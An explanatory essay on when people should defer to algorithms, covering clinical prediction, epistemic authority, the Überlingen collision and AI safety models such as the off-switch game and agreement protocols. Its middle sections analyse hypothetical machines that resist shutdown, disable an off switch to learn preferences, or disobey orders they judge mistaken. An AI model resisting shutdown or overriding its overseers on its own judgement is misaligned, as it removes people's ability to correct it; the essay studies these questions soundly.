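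Showing that broken legs exist, then, isn't enough. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) formally states the broken-leg condition as a probability above zero, in both directions, that the person is right where the algorithm is wrong. An algorithm can satisfy this condition and still be better than the person both at detecting a disease and at ruling it out.

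Grove and Meehl also answer clinicians who say that they use both methods. When a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the committee predicts that he will do badly, the school can't both admit and reject him. Others object that statistics are irrelevant to a unique individual. Grove and Meehl ask them to imagine a single round of Russian roulette with a choice of two revolvers, one with a bullet in one of its six chambers and the other with bullets in five. The player would be foolish to ignore the odds, even though he is unique and will play only once.

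### Whether a verdict replaces one's own reasons

Joseph Raz made a similar argument in political philosophy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he held that an authority is normally justified if people comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by acting on their own judgement. The directive then replaces those reasons in their deliberation rather than being weighed against them. An arbitrator's decision, for example, is already based on the merits of the case, so a party who weighs the merits against it afterwards counts them twice. A person who follows the authority only when she agrees with it also loses the benefit of its better judgement.

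Linda Zagzebski extended this account from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). If I have good reason to think I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself, the fact that the authority believes something replaces my own reasons on the question.

Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who has set her own reasons aside cannot notice when an authority's verdict is outrageous. She would treat the expert as an adviser, whose opinion is evidence to weigh with everything else one knows, even if it often outweighs the rest. Raz had considered a related difficulty and distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. A long sum can be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they add it up again, whereas a tiny error is obvious if the total is a whole number and exactly one of the figures has a decimal fraction. He left open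 whether a clear mistake cancels an authority's claim to obedience, but pointed out that people could make such an exception without redoing the authority's work. A prediction that overlooks a broken leg is a clear mistake in the same sense.

The two accounts often lead to the same decision. If the person in the running example adds the AI's verdict to her own evidence, the AI is still more likely to be right when they disagree, by 24 to 14, so she should follow it, as Zagzebski's account recommends. The accounts diverge when her confidence varies from case to case. Suppose she is 95% sure and the AI disagrees. If people like her are right 95% of the time when they feel that sure, she has about an 83% chance of being right and should override the AI. If they are right only 70% of the time, her chance is about 37%. Lackey's approach therefore gives better results for people whose confidence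 matches how often they are right, and Zagzebski's protects people whose confidence does not.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies the dispute to AI systems and sides with Lackey. It proposes that a user should treat the output of an AI with recognised authority in a field as a contributory reason for a belief, alongside her independent reasons. It argues that people need to keep assessing an AI's reliability rather than assume it. It also argues that AI systems can reinforce particular viewpoints in ways that are hard to challenge, so users must still be able to recognise when deference is misleading them. These are good reasons for people to keep forming their own judgements, but weaker reasons to act on those judgements in each case. A hospital, for example, could have its doctors record an independent diagnosis, follow the AI's for the time being, and compare the two every few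 months.

### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after one crew received contradictory directions from a person and a machine, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. It first alerts the pilots to traffic, then advises them to climb or descend if the danger grows. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate their advice so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

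A Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots on board, and a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. Both were at 36,000 feet, at night, on crossing courses. The official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), found that the air traffic control company in Zurich had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. The controller on duty did not notice in time that the two aircraft were getting too close.

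Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS announced traffic in both cockpits. Seven seconds later the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. The captain, an instructor who was supervising the pilot at the controls, told him to descend while the controller was still speaking. With 36 seconds left, the pilot pushed the control column forward, and in the same second TCAS issued the advisory "climb, climb". In the Boeing it issued "descend, descend". The Boeing's captain, alone at the controls because his copilot had just gone to the lavatory, began to descend about two seconds later.

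In the Tupolev, a third pilot who had no duties on the flight pointed out the TCAS command to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls pulled back enough to stop the descent from steepening, but the controller repeated his instruction to descend and the captain acknowledged it. The controller also reported the other aircraft at two o'clock, to their right, when it was on their left. The pilot pushed the column forward again.

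TCAS advised the Boeing crew to descend faster, and they did. It later advised the Tupolev crew to climb faster, and the third pilot again said that TCAS was telling them to climb. The Boeing crew did not report their TCAS descent to Zurich until 13 seconds before the collision. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

The Tupolev captain's choice was not obviously unreasonable. The controller had radar and formal authority, and he had spoken first. If the Boeing had stayed level, descending would have separated the two planes. But the controller had not accounted for the advisory that was sending the Boeing down as well.

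Überlingen differs from a disagreement between one expert and one formula. "Climb" was good advice for the Tupolev partly because the Boeing crew had been told to descend. *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* reports that the advisories were coordinated and that only the Boeing crew followed theirs. Suppose that each crew independently follows its advisory 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. Both crews will follow in 81% of encounters. In another 18%, exactly one will, and both aircraft will climb or both will descend. A crew that overrides its advisory can therefore make the other crew's correct response dangerous, even if its own reasoning is sound.

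The rules of the time did not make this clear. BFU listed incomplete, unstandardised and partly contradictory TCAS regulations as a systemic cause. These regulations came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, and from national authorities, manufacturers and airlines. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that national regulators and manufacturers interpreted the required procedures differently because ICAO's rules were ambiguous. Pilots trained in the United States already followed TCAS over a controller, and ICAO has since adopted the same position, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory at once, even if a controller has told them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.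 Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

Several features of the task make this a sound standing rule. TCAS only has to choose a vertical manoeuvre from a few measurements, such as distance, height and closing speed. Engineers can therefore test it on very large numbers of simulated encounters and measure how often it keeps aircraft apart. The crews also have no time to work out a better answer. In 36 seconds the Tupolev crew raised the right question but did not settle it, and a rule agreed in advance would have done so. Finally, each crew's safety depends on predicting what the other will do.

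A parole board answers a narrow question and can have a measured record, but it has weeks to decide, and departing from a formula doesn't endanger another board. It can check a claimed exception that the formula doesn't account for, write down why it departed from the formula and count how often it was right. The only argument for forbidding all departures is therefore the formula's better record, and the formula needs a larger lead to justify that rule. MCAS on the 737 MAX also acted within seconds, but it relied on one sensor when pilots could compare two, so a system's speed alone doesn't justify obeying it.

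### Incomplete objectives and unfamiliar cases

A record measures success only at the task that was scored. Suppose a formula correctly gives a prisoner a 30% chance of reoffending. Whether a parole board should release him also depends on how bad it is to free someone who reoffends compared with detaining someone who wouldn't. If it is twice as bad, release has the lower expected harm (0.3 × 2 = 0.6, against 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for detention). If it is three times as bad, the expected harm of release rises to 0.9, and the board should detain him. The formula's record of predicting reoffending is the same in both cases, so it can't show which weighting is right.

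Recht argues against Meehl that a family doctor or a trial judge often considers benefits that the actuarial score omits, and that the person affected cares more about her own case than about the average. Supporters of the better-record view can reply that the formula should make the forecast and people should set the weights openly, before any case arrives. On this view, a judge who thinks the weights are too harsh should argue for changing them for everyone, because adjusting them only for defendants she sympathises with would be unfair to the others.

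This reply is convincing where people can state their values in advance, but much less so where they discover them only when they meet a case nobody foresaw. The exception in ICAO's rule serves a similar purpose. TCAS is built to avoid other aircraft, so a crew that receives a warning about the ground should respond to that first.

A good record can also go out of date. Recht notes that populations change faster than people update their formulas, and that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they lose their value within years. Grove and Meehl answer the related worry that a formula from one clinic may fail in another. They argue that a formula that beats clinicians by 20% in one clinic and loses 10% in the move is still ahead. Clinicians' habits of judgement also come from other places and earlier patients, so they face the same problem. Grove and Meehl recommend that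 anyone still in doubt have somebody tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

That number is about right for the running example. Over 300 cases, the AI would finish about 30 right answers ahead of the person, give or take about 11, which is fairly strong evidence that it is better. Over 30 cases it would lead by about 3, give or take 3, which could easily be luck. Decisions that come up only a few times in a career can't produce a long enough record for either party. A tally also doesn't protect anyone against a sudden change, because it shows errors only after they happen. If the developer replaces the model behind an AI system, the old tally describes a system no longer in use.

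Following the better party can also make it harder to notice when it stops being better. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which a strong advantage for the algorithm weakened people's correction of its errors. Recht likewise warns that practitioners who constantly defer to mechanical rules may lose their expertise. A doctor who has followed a reliable program for years may have stopped looking for the unusual facts about a patient that the program doesn't take into account. With a simple formula, the score for a patient unlike any in its data also looks the same as the score for a familiar one.

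## The case for a machine that defers when it is unsure

A formula that gives no warning when a patient is unlike those in its data gives people no reason to step in. If it estimated its chance of being wrong, it could act alone on the cases it handles well and ask a person about the rest. Some AI safety researchers want machines to work like this, especially when the machine is unsure what the person wants. A person may be worse at forecasting than the machine, but she usually knows more about her own preferences, so the machine can learn something from her objection that is not in its data.

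The machine lets her stop it because her wish to stop it is evidence that stopping is better, not because she is responsible for the outcome or because the decision is hers to make. It therefore treats even an order as advice. This isn't sycophancy, since the machine gives way only as far as her judgement is informative. The approach is attractive because a machine built to serve her interests would have its own reason to leave the off switch alone. But that reason disappears if the machine concludes that it can judge better without her.

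### The off-switch game

A machine that pursues almost any fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would remove that reason. In their game, a robot is considering an action that has some value U to a person. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her, but she knows U and the robot does not. It has three options:

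- act at once, bypassing her, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which she either allows it, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is higher. Writing E for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, the options are worth:

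- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

Since max(U, 0) is never lower than U or 0, waiting is never worse on average than either alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good. It is an instance of a result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

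How much the robot gains by waiting depends on its uncertainty. Compared with acting, waiting gains it the expected harm she prevents. Suppose its estimates of U follow a bell curve with an average of 1. If the standard deviation is 0.5, U is almost certainly positive and waiting adds only about 0.004. If the standard deviation is 1, waiting adds about 0.08, and if it is 2, about 0.40, because the action is more likely to be bad and she would stop it.

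The robot must also treat her choice as connected to U. Suppose it instead expected her to allow the action with a fixed probability p, whether the action was good or bad. Waiting would then be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the value of the better option between acting and switching off.

### How reliable the person has to be

Suppose an action is worth +4 to a person with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average, which is slightly better than switching off. If the person always judges correctly, asking her first yields 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, since she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

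Now suppose that she judges correctly only with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. The robot gets +4 when the action is good and she allows it, and −5 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake:

value of asking = 0.6 × 4 × q − 0.4 × 5 × (1 − q) = 4.4q − 2

This is more than 0.4 when q exceeds about 0.55. So the robot should ask someone who is right only 56% of the time, even though its own guess that the action is good is right 60% of the time. This person makes more mistakes than the robot would, but stops more than half of the bad actions, and the harm from a bad action is greater than the benefit from a good one.

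If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting has an expected payoff of 3.55. Asking a person who is right with probability q has an expected payoff of 4.05q − 0.25, so asking is better only if the person is right more than about 94% of the time.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a flawless judge | Ask if the person is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
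| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 55% of the time |
| 80% | 2.20 | 3.20 | 76% of the time |
| 95% | 3.55 | 3.80 | 94% of the time |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 99% of the time |

A designer can't replace this calculation with a fixed confidence threshold for acting, because the right threshold also depends on the stakes. If the bad outcome counted as a loss of 50 instead of 5, a robot that was 95% sure should ask anyone who is right more than about 60% of the time.

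Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It is clear what the car should do, and the child can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer her a big red off switch. They also analysed a more capable person, who makes mistakes mainly when little depends on her choice. If the robot's estimates of U follow a bell curve, its gain from waiting is

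gain = (variance of the estimates) × (her responsiveness) − |average estimate| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how strongly the person's willingness to allow the robot's action rises with the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when the robot is very unsure or she is very discerning, but not when the robot is nearly sure and she often overrules it for no good reason.

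Assuming a bell curve is convenient but not always realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) showed that the robot can choose correctly for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes if it has five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the person's chance of judging correctly in each case.

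Whether asking a supervisor helps depends on her accuracy with good actions and with bad ones, which can differ. Suppose again that the robot is 95% sure. If she allows 99% of good actions but stops only 70% of bad ones, asking her yields 3.69, more than the 3.55 from acting without asking. If she stops 99% of bad actions but allows only 70% of good ones, asking her yields 2.66. A confident machine benefits from a supervisor who rarely objects without cause, even if she misses some of its errors. One who objects too readily does more harm than good, like the expert who saw broken legs everywhere.

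These thresholds are correct only if the machine is right about 95% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%. Suppose that the actions it rates at 95% are good only 60% of the time, and that the person is right 90% of the time. The machine acts without asking, because the person's 90% is below the 94% threshold for asking, and gets 0.40 on average instead of the 1.96 it would get by asking. Too little confidence also lowers the average. If the machine puts the chance at 60% when it is really 95%, it will ask a person who is right 80% of the time and get 2.99 instead of the 3.55 it would get by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in a version with simulated customers, where the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of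 actions it could choose from.

### Machines that cannot register doubt

Many machine-learning systems produce a best estimate without any measure of how uncertain it is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines how this affects deference. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends the other a message. Here a person sends a robot a list of comparisons, such as that she prefers a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The robot uses the list to estimate how much she would like a new recipe, then makes it, does nothing or leaves the choice to her. Some of her comparisons are mistaken because she can't reliably tell similar recipes apart.

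Benavoli and colleagues proved that a robot will defer to such a person only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Uncertainty isn't enough, because her judgement may be too poor to be worth consulting. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots received 30 comparisons and estimated her preferences by four methods. The three methods that measured uncertainty led to similar decisions, and each deferred in some of the runs. The fourth kept only the single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, and never deferred. The simulations illustrate the theorem and didn't test any deployed system, but they mean that a designer can rule out deference by choosing a method that keeps only the best estimate.

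Asking also takes up the person's time. Benavoli and colleagues show that if each question carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never asks, even if the person's judgement is perfect. In the +4/−5 example, asking a person with perfect judgement gains an average of 2.0 when the robot is 60% sure and 0.25 when it is 95% sure. If the penalty is 0.3 per question, the robot should ask at 60% and act without asking at 95%.

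They criticise Wängberg and colleagues for representing an irrational person as someone who seeks the worst outcome, which is an odd description of human error. But with only two options, choosing wrongly by mistake has the same result as choosing wrongly on purpose, so the criticism doesn't affect the five-number calculation. Their more serious criticism is that the robot in the earlier version never learns what the person prefers.

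### Orders from a fallible person

A robot that works with someone for months can learn from what she tells it to do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this as a series of steps. At each step, the person orders an action, and the robot carries out either that action or another. They share a reward, which is a weighted sum of the action's features. For a car journey, the features might be travel time and noise, and the weights would be how much she cares about each. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders, and she sometimes orders something that isn't best for her.

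Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward that it earns on average compared with always following orders:

autonomy advantage = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0, so a robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying. In the simplified version that Milli and colleagues analyse, where one step doesn't affect the next, the best robot averages the weights that the human's orders so far make plausible and chooses the action that scores highest under that average. It never does worse on average than a blindly obedient robot, because obeying is always one of its options.

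They proved that this best policy amounts to blind obedience only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never makes a mistake, every order is the best action under all the weights that are still possible, so the robot cannot do better by disobeying. But a person's past orders can reveal her mistakes. Suppose a passenger has chosen the quiet road on nineteen similar journeys and selects the motorway on the twentieth. She may have pressed the wrong button, and a car that has learned her tastes might serve her better by taking the quiet road.

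In the simulations, the robot chose among 10 actions with 10 features each, and the researchers drew the features and the person's weights at random. The robot estimated her weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the set that made her past orders most probable. As it learned, its advantage rose towards the highest possible level, and its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were best for her. When the person was less rational, the robot's advantage grew more slowly because her orders were noisier evidence, but it eventually became larger because there was more room for improvement.

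### When the machine has the wrong model of the person

The passenger may also have chosen the motorway because she felt carsick, and a car that considers only time and noise could not infer that. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that considered too few features and others that considered too many. The robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could end up doing worse than a blindly obedient robot. The robots with extra features obeyed more than a robot with the correct list, but still eventually reached the full autonomy advantage.

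Suppose a navigation system considers only travel time and offers routes of 20, 30 and 40 minutes. The driver orders the 30-minute route because it avoids a steep hill. Someone who cared only about time would choose the shortest route or, if she enjoyed driving, the longest. The middle route is never best on time alone, so the system can only treat the driver's order as a mistake. If it also considered steepness, the order would make sense. If it considered an irrelevant feature, such as the number of bridges, it might attribute the order to that feature and would then follow the order. After more orders, it would learn that the driver doesn't care about bridges.

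Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had come first. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate should follow almost any first order, because some set of weights nearly always explains a single choice. If the robot would often have refused, its list is probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

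A wrong estimate of how error-prone the person is also doesn't change the maximum likelihood robot's choices, though it can change those of the robot that is best in theory. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that designers should err on the side of obedience until the robots' models are much better. This is sensible, since an unnecessary feature slows the robot somewhat, while a missing one can make it do more harm than good. However, the simulated person's mistakes are random. Someone who repeatedly orders what she will later regret gives the robot consistent evidence of the wrong preferences, and the test for missing features might not detect anything unusual.

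A robot with the right list of goals can also misread how the person communicates. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Only the person knows which shape she wants. At one point she can place a block on top of the structure or at its side. The shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows either move.

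Suppose the robot gives the right shape a probability of 30%. It assumes that she builds as if she were working alone, so it expects someone who wants the other shape to choose the side half of the time. When she places a block at the side, the probability of the right shape rises to only 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%. The robot still considers the other shape more likely and completes it, as it also does if she places the block on top. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, neither of her moves can correct it.

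To remedy this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume its user chooses her moves partly to inform it. A user who wanted the other shape would have placed the block on top, because that move is unambiguous, so the robot can infer the right shape from a block at the side. This works for tasks in which a single move can reveal the goal. Other researchers have objected that the assumption could mislead a robot whose user isn't trying to teach it anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot would still respond more to what the user does, which gives her more control over the result.

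### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a more general objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns, and none once it has learned everything it can. If it can foresee that point, it also has a reason to stop people from switching it off before then.

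Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. This is strong evidence against blue paperclips, but the machine can't tell which of the other two theories is right. It could let the programmer switch it off, which seems reasonable because people will then pursue whatever they do want. It could also resist, find out that people prefer red, and fill the world with red paperclips. It would estimate that this is better than being off, even though people want none of the three.

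The same option can change the result of the off-switch game. If the person in the +4/−5 example is right 90% of the time, asking her yields 1.96. A robot that could disable the switch, study her past choices and then judge correctly 95% of the time would get 2.18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that their game makes her decision the robot's only source of information about what she wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, along with a suitably uncertain robot and a sufficiently rational person.

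Whether she should mind depends on whether the 95% is accurate. If it is, the robot serves her slightly better by deciding alone. If its model leaves out something she cares about, the figure is wrong and she can no longer correct it. Milli and colleagues found both outcomes in small-scale simulations.

Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game, argued in Astral Codex Ten that the paperclip story depends on a machine that gives zero probability to what people really want. No amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero, so designers should start with a very broad range of possible preferences. A machine that started this way would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Russell also pointed out that continuing to observe is itself an action. If it is certain to be harmless, nobody needs to prevent it, and if it isn't, the machine should propose it and wait as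 before. He thought small errors would be tolerable, because if the machine's final estimate secured 99.9% of the value people could have had, they would probably still be much better off than through their own efforts.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people can state today would lead the machine to a final estimate far from human values, so the 0.1% error is much too optimistic. A perfect rule would produce a machine that nobody needed to stop. But if the designers had made a mistake in the rule, the machine still wouldn't let them correct it.

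Astral Codex Ten says the central question is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell is right that this requires a flaw in the machine's initial assumptions or its way of learning. But an off switch is meant for flaws that the designers overlooked, and they can't check a list of everything people might care about. So the objection defeats the claim that uncertainty alone will keep a very capable machine under control. It is much weaker against a diagnostic program that refers doubtful scans to a doctor, because the program has no means of resisting her and its developers can compare its confidence with its results.

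Two later proposals make deference depend less on the machine's doubts. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, a machine chooses between acting and asking. It learns from rewards when to ask, so it can keep asking even when it is sure of itself, but the designers have to reward asking in the right situations. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown command to the off-switch game. The machine should neither block nor provoke the command, and should otherwise do its job well. The proposal also requires the person's preferences about the task to be independent of her preferences about shutdown. This makes the command more like an instruction, which is closer to what people who want the final decision are asking for.

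### When each side has seen something different

In the original game, the person knows everything she needs to judge the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider what happens when the machine has information that she lacks. In their main example, she wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the machine doesn't. The machine has some code for deleting the files and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

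| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always asks before running the code, without telling her whether it is legacy or modern. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1. They do better if the machine runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then yields 1 on average. Modern code yields 2.5, because she allows it only on version 2.0, so the overall average is 1.75. This is the best they can do without another way to communicate. A machine that serves a perfectly rational person should therefore sometimes act without asking her.

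If the machine could tell her which code it had, she would allow only the combinations worth +3 and +5, and the average would rise to 2. It could then ask every time without any loss. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either party can report everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without loss. The same is true if one party already knows everything the other knows, whether that party is the person or the machine.

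Partial improvements have less predictable effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the person at first knows only whether she has some form of version 1 or version 2, and the machine asks about both kinds of code. When she learns the full version number, the best average result rises from 1 to 1.33, but the machine asks about only one kind of code and runs the other at once. Giving the machine a few more messages to send can also make it ask less often. If she doesn't realise that the machine's decision to ask is informative, knowing more can even make the pair's results worse.

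These constructed examples show that such effects can occur, but not how common they are. They assume that there is only one decision and that asking questions has no downside. Even so, they are a reason not to judge a machine's safety by how often it asks for approval, since a change that improves the joint decision can make it ask less. They also suggest that a machine contributes much less than it could when it only asks for approval.

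## The case for exchanging estimates and dividing the cases

A doctor who presses on a patient's abdomen can see the patient's reaction, which is hard to enter into a diagnostic program. The program was trained on data from far more patients than she will ever treat. If each has information the other lacks, letting one of them decide every case wastes the other's information. Supporters of a more equal arrangement would have the doctor and the program exchange estimates until they roughly agree, or use a rule to send each case to whichever is more likely to be right.

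### Aumann's agreement theorem

The case for exchanging estimates starts from a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), by the game theorist Robert Aumann. It concerns two people who share a prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to everything before seeing any evidence. They then see different evidence and update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. If each knows the other's resulting estimate, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal. This is because a rational person's estimate is itself evidence, and two people who knowingly kept different estimates would be ignoring some of it.

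Suppose a doctor and a program both start at 50% for a disease. Her examination raises her odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, while the laboratory results lower the program's odds to 1 to 9, or 10%. She states her 80%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the patient has the disease, the program can multiply the odds, 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, and answer about 31%. From that answer she can work out the strength of the laboratory evidence and arrive at 31% too. If the laboratory results had also raised the odds to 4 to 1, both would have ended at 16 to 1, or 94%, whereas averaging their first estimates would have left them at 80%.

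Later work made the theorem more practical. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that if there are finitely many possibilities, two such people who take turns stating their estimates will agree after a finite number of turns. Aaronson (2005) showed that they will probably come close to agreement after a number of messages that doesn't depend on how complicated the subject is. But all these results assume that both parties have the same, correct prior and can calculate exactly what each message implies. A doctor and a program trained on other hospitals' records don't share a prior, and in realistic problems the calculation can be too hard even for a computer.

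### Agreement between less than perfect reasoners

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replace perfect rationality with a much weaker requirement. In their procedure, the program and the person consider a new case each day. The program states an estimate between 0 and 1, the person replies with hers, and they take turns until their latest estimates differ by at most a chosen tolerance, ε. They never exchange the underlying evidence. Afterwards, both learn the outcome.

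Each party has to be conversation-calibrated. Ordinary calibration requires that, of all the cases to which the doctor gives 60%, 60% turn out to have the disease. Conversation calibration requires this separately for each round and for each estimate that the other party has just given. For any values v and w, and on the days when the conversation gets that far,

average outcome when the program has just stated w and the doctor replies v = v

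So if the program has just stated 30% and the doctor replies 60%, about 60% of such patients should have the disease. She needn't take account of everything either of them stated earlier. Any perfectly rational reasoner with a correct prior meets this condition in the long run, but many less capable reasoners can too, including a program running a fairly simple algorithm.

Collina and colleagues proved that if both parties are conversation-calibrated closely enough, then on all but a fraction δ of days they come within ε of each other after at most

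2 / (ε² × δ) rounds,

and that their final estimates are no less accurate on average than those they started with. The proof works by tracking the squared error. When the program has stated 30%, the doctor has replied 60%, and 60% of the patients do have the disease, her estimate has an average squared error that is 0.3² = 0.09 lower than the program's. Any reply that differs by more than ε therefore reduces the error on those cases by at least ε². While more than a fraction δ of the conversations are still going, each round lowers the average error over all days by at least ε² × δ. The error can't exceed 1 or fall below 0, so this can happen at most 1/(ε² × δ) times. The 2 in the formula allows for imperfect calibration.

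For ε = δ = 0.2, which means the doctor and the program get within 20 percentage points of each other on 80% of days, the bound is 2 / (0.04 × 0.2) = 250 rounds. Exchanging that many messages would be impractical for any doctor, but the bound covers every possible sequence of cases, including one an adversary designed to prolong the conversation, and it assumes that each round achieves only the minimum improvement. In the example above, the doctor and the program agreed after three messages. The bound also allows for an initial error of 1, which a forecaster would have only if she were always certain and always wrong. A calibrated forecaster's average squared error on yes/no questions is at most 0.25, which leaves room for only about 31 reductions of 0.008.

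The time needed to become calibrated is a bigger obstacle. The number of days in the guarantee grows with 1/(ε⁶ × δ³), which is about two million for these values, before a constant factor. A doctor who sees 5,000 patients a year would need about 400 years. This is also a worst case, and a program could pool its conversations with many doctors. Still, it suggests that the theorem is more useful for explaining why exchanging estimates can work than for predicting how any one pair will do.

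The theorem also needs the person to be calibrated. Collina and colleagues can convert any predictive model into a program that is conversation-calibrated with whomever it talks to, but there is no such procedure for a doctor. The students in Yaniv's study moved only 27% of the way towards advice that deserved more weight. A doctor who did the same might start at 80%, receive a well-founded estimate of 31%, and reply with 67%. If only a third of such patients are ill, her reply is less accurate than the advice she received, and the guarantee no longer applies.

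In a less demanding variant, the two parties exchange recommended actions, such as "order a scan", and stop when each considers the other's choice at most ε worse than its own, on a scale of value from 0 to 1. Each party's underlying estimates must be unbiased for each pair of recommendations, but she never has to state a number. The bound falls to roughly 1/(ε × δ), or 25 rounds for the same values.

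### What an agreed estimate can leave out

Two parties can agree on an estimate without using everything they know between them. Suppose a patient will react badly to a drug if, and only if, he has exactly one of two genetic markers. Half of all patients carry each marker, independently of the other. The doctor has the patient's test result for one marker, and the program has the result for the other. Both estimate the risk at 50%, so they agree at once, but by combining their results they could have predicted with certainty whether he would react.

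*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that rules out such cases. Whenever the parties' combined information would improve on predicting the average, at least one party's own information must also do so, even if only slightly. The marker example fails this condition because neither marker is useful alone. When the condition holds, the parties can reach estimates about as accurate as the best formula of a given kind, such as a weighted sum, that uses everything both of them know. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) has since extended the idea from pairs to chains, in which each party learns once and passes its prediction on, without a conversation.

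Exchanging only recommendations can lose still more. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which two parties, Alice and Bob, have different information and must answer a yes-or-no question. In one case, Alice first estimates a 70% chance that the answer is yes. Bob combines her estimate with his own information and states 55%. Alice can infer what he knows from the size of the drop, and combining that with the rest of her information brings her to 45%, so the right answer is no. If they exchange only recommendations, both say yes, Alice learns nothing from Bob's answer, and they settle on the wrong one. This happens in a quarter of all cases in the example.

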